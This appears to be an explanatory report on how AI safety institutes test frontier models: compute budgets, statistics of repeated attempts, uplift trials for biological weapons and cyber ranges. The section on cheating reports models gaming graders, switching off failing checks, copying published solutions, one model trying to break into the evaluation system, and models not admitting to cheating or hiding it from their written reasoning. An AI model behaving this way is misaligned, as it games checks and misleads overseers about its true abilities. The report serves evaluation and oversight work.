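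Tight token limits particularly distort estimates of how long a task a model can complete, because longer tasks need more tokens and are cut off first. UK AISI estimated models' time horizons on its cyber tasks, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that they complete 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend among models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. An institute that kept its old limit for consistency would underestimate both the newest models and the speed of progress.

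UK AISI concludes that tests with a fixed computing budget can systematically understate what agents can do. It now tests at several budgets and reports how success changes between them. If success is still rising at the highest budget, the score is only a lower bound. The evidence that fixed budgets understate ability is strong for cyber tasks and weaker elsewhere. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout, so a different one might show larger gains on HealthBench. Results from METR suggest that on some software tasks, agents stop improving at high budgets.

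There is also evidence that tests using much less computing can be good enough for some purposes. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes work that cut the computing for HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. But a government cannot learn from a ranking whether the top model can break into a hospital's network. An institute can drop most of its easy questions and use the computing it saves for long attempts at the hard ones.

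### How many attempts

Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 18% in 10 attempts and 87% in 100. Evaluators call the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts "pass@k". Pass rates of this kind are the main statistic that UK AISI reports from its pre-release tests, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an account of the institute's own work.

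A 2% success rate is enough for an attacker who can recognise a success and pay for repeated failures. At $10 an attempt, such an attacker would spend about $500 for each success ($10 divided by 0.02). Irregular has proposed this cost per success as a measure of whether an attack is affordable. Evaluators can also use it to help set the token limit. The cost per success is lowest at an intermediate limit, because almost nothing succeeds with a very low limit, and with a very high one the evaluator pays for long runs that continue after the model has made a fatal mistake.

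If a model never succeeds at a task, evaluators can still calculate how high its success rate might be. If the success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is roughly 3/n once n is more than about 20. After 30 failures, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failures, which costs $3,000 for a single task at $10 a run. With the five attempts per task that McFadyen and colleagues used, five failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%. Five attempts per task are enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but they provide very little information about any single task. The same calculation applies to trials with human participants, which have far fewer attempts.

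Both formulas assume independence, which often fails. A model that averages 2% across 50 tasks might have a 2% chance on every task, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve about 87% of them. Or it might always solve one task and never solve the other 49, in which case 100 attempts would still solve only 2%. The average is the same in both cases, so evaluators have to look at the results task by task.

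A faulty tool can also make every run fail for the same reason, in which case 30 failures provide no more evidence than one. If the 30 attempts are ten at each of three tasks, and the model always gets the same result on the same task, the evaluators have only three independent results, and the upper bound for other tasks of that kind is 63%, not 10%. Real attackers learn from each failure, so their chances of success may rise faster than the formula predicts.

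p also changes when evaluators divide one budget among several attempts, because each attempt is then shorter. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that models solved 61% of the questions with ten short attempts and 42% with one long attempt on the same total budget. On FrontierMath the difference was only 3 points, and three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one.

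### What NIST's statistical report adds

In February 2026 CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, and another part of NIST published NIST AI 800-3, a report on how to calculate the uncertainty in benchmark scores. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises it. Evaluators often report one accuracy figure without specifying whether it measures "benchmark accuracy" (how well the model does on the particular questions in the test) or "generalized accuracy" (how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions). A government usually wants generalized accuracy, since no attacker will face exactly the tasks in its test.

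The two can have the same estimate and very different uncertainty. With n questions and m runs of each, let B be the variance in the model's success rate between questions and W the average variance between runs of the same question. The standard errors are then

benchmark accuracy: √(W / nm)

generalized accuracy: √(B / n + W / nm).

With 50 questions, five runs of each, B = 0.15 and W = 0.10, the 95% margin is about 4 points for benchmark accuracy and 11 for generalized accuracy. Fifty runs of each question would shrink the benchmark margin to about 1 point but hardly change the generalized one, because only more questions can reduce B/n. An institute that repeats a few tasks hundreds of times will therefore learn little about the danger those tasks were supposed to represent, however precisely it measures performance on them. For the same reason, two models can differ clearly on a benchmark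 when there is no good evidence that they differ on questions of that kind in general.

NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a standard method in other sciences that AI evaluators seldom use. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that the probability p of a right answer follows log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b. Evaluators estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from the results. NIST tried the method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. Where its assumptions held, it gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower margins of error.

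On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the fitted difficulties, which estimate how hard the models found each question, were only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. That is a reason for caution when an institute announces that a model has solved an "expert-level" task. NIST also compared two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83% on each. The models were fairly consistent across repeated attempts at the same question about tables but more erratic on questions about logical fallacies, so trying again should help more with the logical fallacies.

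A statistical model cannot make up for a badly chosen test. NIST's three benchmarks consist of questions with fixed answers, which are much simpler than agent tasks. UK AISI already uses a related technique on its cyber tasks, recalculating the time horizon 1,000 times from random resamples of tasks and runs. For Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the upper error bars were very large because both models solved nearly all of UK AISI's longest tasks. Narrowing the error bars required writing harder tasks.

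### Leaked questions and unreliable graders

Evaluators usually try to keep their questions secret so that they don't end up in a model's training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that in July 2026 NIST launched a testing programme, AI Technology Evaluation, that keeps its data out of developers' reach. But a model with internet access can look up an answer during the test, even if the question is newer than its training data. When the evaluator Scale AI blocked models from a website that hosted many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST.

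The language models that mark open-ended answers also make mistakes, and even a low error rate badly distorts the results when real successes are rare. Suppose the true success rate is 2%, and the grader recognises every success but wrongly passes 5% of failures. The measured rate will be about 7%, and most of the recorded successes will be mistakes. If its errors were independent, such a grader would almost certainly pass at least one of 100 attempts at a task the model cannot do. Any high pass@k based on a language model's marking therefore needs checking. McFadyen and colleagues checked theirs and found that unreliable marking did not explain their gains from repeated attempts.

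*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that members of the International Network ran on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two language models and human reviewers judged the agents' behaviour in nine languages, and the institutes calculated how often the models and humans disagreed. However, the reviewers could see the models' verdicts, which may have inflated agreement. Having people judge a sample without seeing those verdicts would test the models' grading better.

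### Cheating

When a model cheats on a test, its score is accurate but measures something other than the intended skill. In December 2025 CAISI described two kinds of cheating it had found in its own records. In "solution contamination", the model gets hold of the answer. GPT-5, for example, found published solutions to hacking puzzles online and submitted the hidden strings. In "grader gaming", the model satisfies the automatic check without doing the task. GPT-4o was supposed to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular flaw, but did it by sending endless random data instead. On a software repair benchmark, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks by cheating, for example by switching off the failing check. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most benchmarks, but attempts were much more common.

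UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) measured how often models try to cheat. It defined cheating as taking an action outside a task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. A language model read the record of each run and flagged violations. The institute refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that staff had found by hand. All five models tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some attempts, and they don't show how many attempts succeeded.

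Common methods of cheating included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems other than the target. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one model tried to get into UK AISI's own evaluation system. The institute saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks training methods matter a great deal. However, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, whose work NIST cites, found that more capable models cheated more when given deliberately impossible tasks. Five models are too few to settle the question, and a model given an impossible task has no honest way to succeed.

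Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. In UK AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions. UK AISI staff therefore review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation they publish, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated the published results. This review takes time that evaluators may not have before a release.

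A run in which the model cheated is hard to score. Counting it as a success overstates the model's skill, but counting it as a failure may understate it, since the model might have solved the task without cheating. The best solution is to close the shortcut and rerun the task, which takes even more time. A model that breaks into the grading software has also shown some hacking ability, which evaluators should report separately.

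### What a new institute can borrow

A new institute can start with existing tools. UK AISI released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024, and CAISI also uses it. Inspect sends tasks to models, handles errors and records everything that happens. An add-on, Inspect Scout, helps evaluators search large numbers of transcripts, which is often the only practical way to look for cheating or faulty tools. In 2026 UK AISI also released Transect, which helps evaluators follow a long agent run, decide which parts to examine and check their interpretation against the transcript.

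Another of its tools, optstop, reduces the number of repeated runs. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that evaluators set the precision they need, and optstop ends the runs on a task or group of tasks once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because the test may be meant to detect a single rare success. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores. *Knowing When to Stop*, the accompanying paper, gives the test design as 200 questions with ten repeats each. An evaluation with fewer repeats has fewer runs to skip. Evaluators who don't yet trust the tool can run the full test and have optstop report what it would have skipped.

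An institute that uses public software such as Inspect still has to supply its own secret tasks and people who can tell when a transcript looks wrong. It also needs computers, a safe place to run untrusted code and a way to manage access to models. UK AISI published its methods for these in June 2026 as an "Engineering Playbook". Sharing tools makes results easier to compare and reproduce, but a bug in Inspect could give institutes in London and Washington the same wrong answer. Institutes that get the same result should therefore check whether a shared mistake caused it.

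## Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift

The only conclusive way to find out whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon would be to let someone try. No responsible government will do that, so testers rely on substitutes. These range from written questions and planning tasks, to tests in which the model operates scientific software, to trials in which people attempt laboratory tasks with harmless materials. Models have done very well on the inexpensive tests, and much of the debate is about how far that success carries over to laboratory work.

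### Questions and plans

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on chemistry and one on biology, covering experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. People with PhDs or comparable experience scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry ones. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024. By 2025 the best model's biology score was 60% higher than the biologists', or about 61% of the marks, and performance in chemistry was catching up quickly.

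When models scored below experts, question sets were a cheap way for governments to get reassurance, because a model that lacks basic knowledge is unlikely to help much with a weapon. Higher scores have mostly removed that reassurance, but they show only that a model can answer the questions experts thought to ask. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

Troubleshooting questions, in which testers describe a failed experiment and ask what to change, come closer to measuring practical help. UK AISI found models to be up to 90% better than human experts at this, and METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. This matters for misuse because beginners' experiments often fail, and someone working in secret has no colleague to ask for help.

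In a planning task, the model writes a protocol (step-by-step instructions for an experiment). UK AISI uses language models to mark each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. The institute then checked selected protocols in a real laboratory, which makes its marking more credible. The same models could find the pieces of a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) but struggled to design one from start to finish.

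Most planning tests don't check the model's plans in a laboratory. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests planning for a common genetic engineering procedure, uses a simulator, which can't capture every variation in materials, handling or growth. The simulator also stops at the first serious error, so testers can't tell whether the rest of the plan would have worked. The model also gets only one request and one answer, whereas a scientist would report what happened and ask again. A model that fails the test might therefore still be useful over several weeks of conversation.

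The main human trials have been in biology. The public evidence on chemical weapons is mostly models' scores on questions and troubleshooting tasks, and governments should be careful about assuming that the biology results apply to chemical weapons too.

### When the model runs the software

Scientists increasingly use specialised AI tools trained on biological data, for example to design proteins. Running these tools takes some expertise, which a general-purpose model could supply. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents for the research organisation RAND. The agents could choose tools and carry out the first steps of using them, which might make the tools easier for untrained people to use. Designing something that works takes much more than running a tool, and Lee and colleagues recommend testing design ability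 separately.

Some developers keep their tools' code private, partly to prevent misuse. In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether an AI agent could bypass this protection by rebuilding a tool from its published description. They gave four agents the original training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. The agents made three attempts with the scientific paper describing the tool and three with only its abstract. The score is the rebuilt tool's result on one chosen measure, as a percentage of the original's. Claude Opus 5 was the strongest agent overall.

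| Tool | Opus 5 average, abstract only | Opus 5 average, full paper | Average cost per attempt, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-source tool for designing molecules | 101.6% | 100.7% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 101.0% | 109.5% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | 19.6% | 22.8% | $31.24 |

Scores above 100% don't mean that the agent built a better tool, since it was optimising for a single measure that the original scientists had no reason to prioritise. The RFdiffusion3 results are weaker than they look. Opus 5 reached about 60% twice, but both times nearly all the structures it generated were of one type, which may be easier to score well on. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to match the original tool, but when the researchers checked its output, they found that it had submitted a lookup table of known structures.

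Withholding the full paper did little to stop the agents. It lowered the four agents' average scores by 5 to 9 percentage points on ProteinMPNN and did not lower them on the molecular design tool. However, ProteinMPNN's code is public, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence that agents remembered some of their training data. The closed-source tool is a better test of whether agents can work without such memory, but it was also the simplest of the three tools, and the task was too easy to separate the agents. A real imitator would also have to collect the training data. Claude Fable 5 refused the task, so the study did not measure that model's ability.

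*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), AISI's own account of the study, raises the concern that coding agents could undermine controls on who may use a biological AI tool by rebuilding it. That concern now seems justified for simple tools, but the evidence is still against it for the most complex ones.

On the same day, 26 October, AISI published *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), which studies a different protection, removing dangerous material from the data before training an openly released protein model. The paper reports that filtering worked and largely preserved the model's other abilities, but that further training could undo it. Governments would miss both problems if they tested only chatbots.

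The AI Security Institute's index lists only these two posts from 2026 under chemistry and biology, while the institute published cyber results for a series of named models. It withholds the details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse and passes findings directly to companies, UK officials and allied governments. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can check much less of its weapons work than its hacking work.

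### What uplift means

Let p₁ be the success rate of people who have the model and p₀ that of the control group. Testers can report uplift as a difference, p₁ − p₀, or as a ratio, p₁ / p₀, and these can give very different impressions. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only 2 percentage points, while a rise from 40% to 60% adds 20 points but multiplies the rate by only 1.5.

The difference between success rates with and without AI is a better guide to danger than their ratio, because multiplying the difference by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. Among 1,000 people, a rise from 1% to 3% means 20 more successes, and a rise from 40% to 60% means 200. But a trial's success rates depend on how hard the organisers made the task, and nobody knows how often real attackers would succeed without AI. The ratio may carry over better from a trial to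 real attacks, although that is also an assumption, so trials should report both measures.

Many uplift studies report an odds ratio, which readers often misunderstand. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p / (1 − p), so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4. The odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which novices worked on biology questions at a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is an increase of about 12 percentage points, or about 3.4 times the accuracy without AI. The paper's headline figure, "4.16× more accurate", is the odds ratio.

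The gap between an odds ratio and a ratio of success rates grows when success is common. UK AISI found that non-experts with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery (producing a virus from its genetic material) compared with people who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely". If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate with AI, which is 2.7 times as likely.

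The choice of control group can change the measured uplift even more. In a trial of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. The Opus 4 score was 38 points higher than the internet-only score (2.5 times as high) and 21 points higher than the Sonnet 4 score (1.5 times as high).

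Comparison with an internet-only control group shows how much AI adds in total. Comparison with a group using an earlier model shows how much one new release adds, which is closer to the decision a developer has to make. If attackers can already download a model that is nearly as good, holding back the new one won't achieve much. The earlier model is also the better control if uplift is defined as a comparison with the best tools people would otherwise have. But if testers only compare each model with the one before it, every release can look acceptable while the total uplift keeps rising. A government should therefore want the internet-only figure as well, even though that comparison is becoming artificial because search engines now show AI answers that organisers have to block.

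NIST's draft guidance on uplift, SP 2400-801, is open for comment until 22 February 2027, so institutes planning trials this winter will have to do so without a final version.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 10% of people succeed at a task with existing tools and that a new model raises this to 20%. Organisers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such an effect (the trial's "power"), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model makes no difference. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

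n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level, tested in both directions, and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₀ = 0.10 and p₁ = 0.20, this is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196. The trial needs about 196 people per group, or 392 in all.

The number of participants needed depends heavily on the effect size, because the formula divides by the square of the effect size. About 59 people per group are enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 30%. If the control group has an earlier model and already succeeds 16% of the time, detecting a rise to 20% takes about 1,440 people per group. The comparison most relevant to a release decision therefore often needs the most participants.

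The largest laboratory trial so far scheduled 156 hours of work for each participant over eight weeks. For 392 people, that would come to about 61,000 hours. The longest access that developers commonly discuss is about four weeks, half the length of the trial, and the eight weeks do not include recruiting participants or analysing the results. Testers could fit a two-day planning exercise into four weeks if they had the participants ready, but not into the one week that UK AISI had with some models. The developer would also have to let 196 members of the public use its unreleased model, which few companies would want to do.

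Testers can learn more from fewer participants by giving each one many tasks, or by recording how far participants get as well as whether they finish, but neither method helps much if a task takes weeks.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* accepts that long randomised controlled trials (RCTs) don't fit release schedules. It recommends running them separately from releases, ideally every six months, to check whether quick tests are predictive. It says trials are limited more by a shortage of skilled organisers than by a lack of money. Before a release, a government could then run its quick tests on both the new model and the one used in the latest trial. If they score about the same, the trial result is a fair guide to the new model's uplift. If the new model scores much higher, the government would have to decide on safeguards with a warning but no measurement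 of uplift.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran its laboratory trial from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier laboratory trials, including one by Anthropic, either had at most ten participants or were short. Active Site's trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience in the main techniques.

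The organisers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual filters for dangerous content. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but none in biology. Participants got a goal for each task and had to work out the method and find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

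The five tasks represented stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers used a harmless stand-in for the virus, of a kind common in gene therapy. The staff who assessed samples did not know which group each sample came from, and the organisers had registered the main outcome in advance. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Both had a seat on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design.

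The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

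The trial was inconclusive because the tasks were much harder than expected. Its organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence against uplift.

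Some of the other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

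Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is the most informative estimate in the study, but it deserves less confidence than one from a planned analysis because they chose the method after seeing how few people had finished.

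The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had an equipped laboratory and ready-made materials, and they did each task separately rather than as part of one project. But they could work only four hours a day and weren't allowed to study at home. Few were skilled at getting help from a model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

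### Why the scores and the trials disagree

In the computer-based trial, which came out in the same month as Active Site's laboratory trial, AI raised novices' scores substantially. They scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult practical questions, and 41.3% and 10.4% on a test about human pathogens. According to *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which compares the two trials, AI-assisted novices beat experts on three of four question sets. In the laboratory trial, however, AI made no clear difference to who finished.

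Hong and colleagues suggest that scores on test questions overstate how useful models are to beginners. Experts write the questions in technical language and can tell when an answer is wrong, which novices often can't. Much laboratory skill is also "tacit knowledge", which people learn by watching and practising. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. If this is right, a government can expect hands-on work to stop most amateurs even when models score very high on the questions.

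Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, think the models were a large part of the problem. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for the DNA task. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis had recorded 56 as requesting the right ones. Only 12 of them finished, so the failures looked like a lack of manual skill. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 people, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

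The 29 may have been more able or more careful than the rest, so the success rate might not have reached 41% even if everyone had received correct advice. But choosing the materials was a purely intellectual step, the kind an AI model should help with, and the mid-2025 models often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial gives this claim some support. Its organisers had expected untrained people to find growing cells hard, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

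For models released in 2026, the explanation from Rodriguez and colleagues seems stronger. They identify particular errors, show that these made people fail the task, and show that newer models avoid some of them. But as of November 2026 nobody had confirmed the explanation by repeating the laboratory trial with those models, and even with correct advice, people may get stuck at the next manual step. A government would be misusing the trial if it cited the 5.2% and 6.6% figures as evidence that current models are safe. Question scores alone also don't show that a novice can make a weapon.

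UK AISI's own evidence points towards greater danger, but the institute has published little of it. Transformer reports that beginners with an AI model completed difficult laboratory work in the institute's internal studies. That is worrying, but some novices succeed without AI too, so the institute would need to publish a control group's success rate to show how much uplift the model gave.

Nearly all of these trials recruited novices, but trained scientists could be the greater danger. They can spot bad advice and may need help with only one difficult step. GovAI recommends piloting trials with experts now, because such trials will be harder to design. *Bio hazards*, a press article, describes tests in which biology experts used Anthropic's Claude Mythos to plan a catastrophic biological agent. Even the best plans had flaws, and the model tended to encourage unworkable ideas. This early,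 second-hand account deserves less weight than the trials, but it suggests that a model's tendency to agree with users can limit its usefulness to an attacker. Developers are trying to remove that tendency to make models more useful to everyone else.

Even when uplift is measured well, a government setting a threshold for action still has to estimate how much it raises risk, and so far it has little beyond forecasters' judgement to use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase in risk makes sense, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and luck, and some outbreaks would come from accidents that have nothing to do with AI.

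### Radiological and nuclear tests

A university biologist can write and mark a good biology test from published science, but the details of nuclear weapon design are state secrets. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about weapon design is "Restricted Data" from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never seen a government file. A developer's staff therefore can't build a proper test, because without security clearances they don't know which answers are right. A cleared expert who told them that an answer was correct would be confirming a secret. The questions could also reveal what weapon designers consider important.

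Technical knowledge is also a smaller part of the problem for nuclear and radiological weapons. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are extremely hard to produce. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and the main obstacle is getting the material. A test of physics knowledge alone is therefore a poor guide to either danger. Testers need to know whether a model could help someone get past the controls on materials as well.

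In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile, does much of this testing. It began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment in April 2024. In October 2024 President Biden directed the Energy Department in a national security memorandum to develop rapid classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and a secure way to bring companies' models to its facilities.

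NNSA and Anthropic also developed a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with uncleared staff, and Anthropic used the list to generate artificial conversations so that it did not have to hand over its users' real ones. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the filter had classified 96% of conversations correctly in preliminary tests on artificial conversations. This result does not show what the model could do for someone who got past the filter, or how many false alarms the filter would raise among millions of real conversations.

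Civilian testing bodies have a smaller role in testing for nuclear uplift. CAISI leads unclassified tests, and NIST's description of its work mentions biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear ones. UK AISI's trends report also omits nuclear and radiological risks from its list of the areas the institute tests. Both bodies can work with colleagues elsewhere in government who have the classified information. A country without a nuclear weapons programme has very few people who could write the test, so it has to rely on what the developer or a nuclear-armed ally chooses to share.

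## Testing for cyber-attack capability

Governments can test a model's hacking ability much more directly than its ability to help with weapons, because testers can let it carry out a complete attack on a practice network, then replace the network with a fresh copy for the next attempt. Testers also use two simpler kinds of test, isolated puzzles and searches for flaws in real software, which cover less of a real attack.

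### Security puzzles

Most puzzles are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must use software tools to retrieve a hidden string from one self-contained target. UK AISI has 96 such tasks, on skills such as analysing a program without its source code and finding weaknesses in websites or encryption. It uses 70 of them to compare models over time, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Eighteen of the 70 need only a technical background, 25 need one to three years' experience in security, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Because there are only eight expert tasks, each one counts for 12.5 percentage points of a model's expert score.

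Puzzles suit the short time testers get before a release. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods, gives this as one reason the institute committed early to automated tests. But a puzzle leaves out most of an attack. The model can assume that a weakness exists, because the puzzle must have a solution, and it usually needs only one or two skills. Nobody is watching for intruders, and crashing the target has no consequences.

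### Flaws in real software

Real programs are larger and messier than puzzles, and nobody planted their flaws. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Testers tell the model about a flaw, and the model has to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The benchmark gives credit in stages, the highest of which is making the target run any code the attacker chooses. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. OpenAI has since reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, according to SecurityWeek, so the benchmark can't measure further improvement.

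ExploitBench tests only part of cyber-attack capability, because the model starts from a known flaw. It is harder to test whether a model can find a zero-day, a flaw that nobody knew about. Testers can't be sure that a program contains one, so if the model finds nothing, there may have been nothing to find. If it does find one, the testers know of a dangerous flaw in software that people are using, and they need to tell its maker quickly. GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days on its own during OpenAI's tests.

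Irregular, the security company that worked with UK AISI on computing budgets, tests models on real software and hardware in a suite called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Irregular's labels seem to be a poor guide to how difficult challenges are for models, since GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest difficulty category, "Elite".

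### Cyber ranges

A cyber range simulates a network as well as the software running on it. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens. It fully succeeds if it completes every step, but testers also record how far each attempt got so they can compare models that fail. A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes the kind of equipment that controls industrial machinery.

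Ranges test whether a model can keep to a long plan, use what it learned on one machine to reach the next, and recover from mistakes. The Last Ones is still an easy target because its designers planted a route through it, and it has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real network also has staff at work, old equipment and forgotten settings, any of which may hide an intruder, confuse one or let one in.

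### Results from early 2024 to December 2026

Models completed just over 10% of UK AISI's apprentice-level puzzles in early 2024 and an average of 50% by late 2025, according to AISI's trends report. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level puzzles, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

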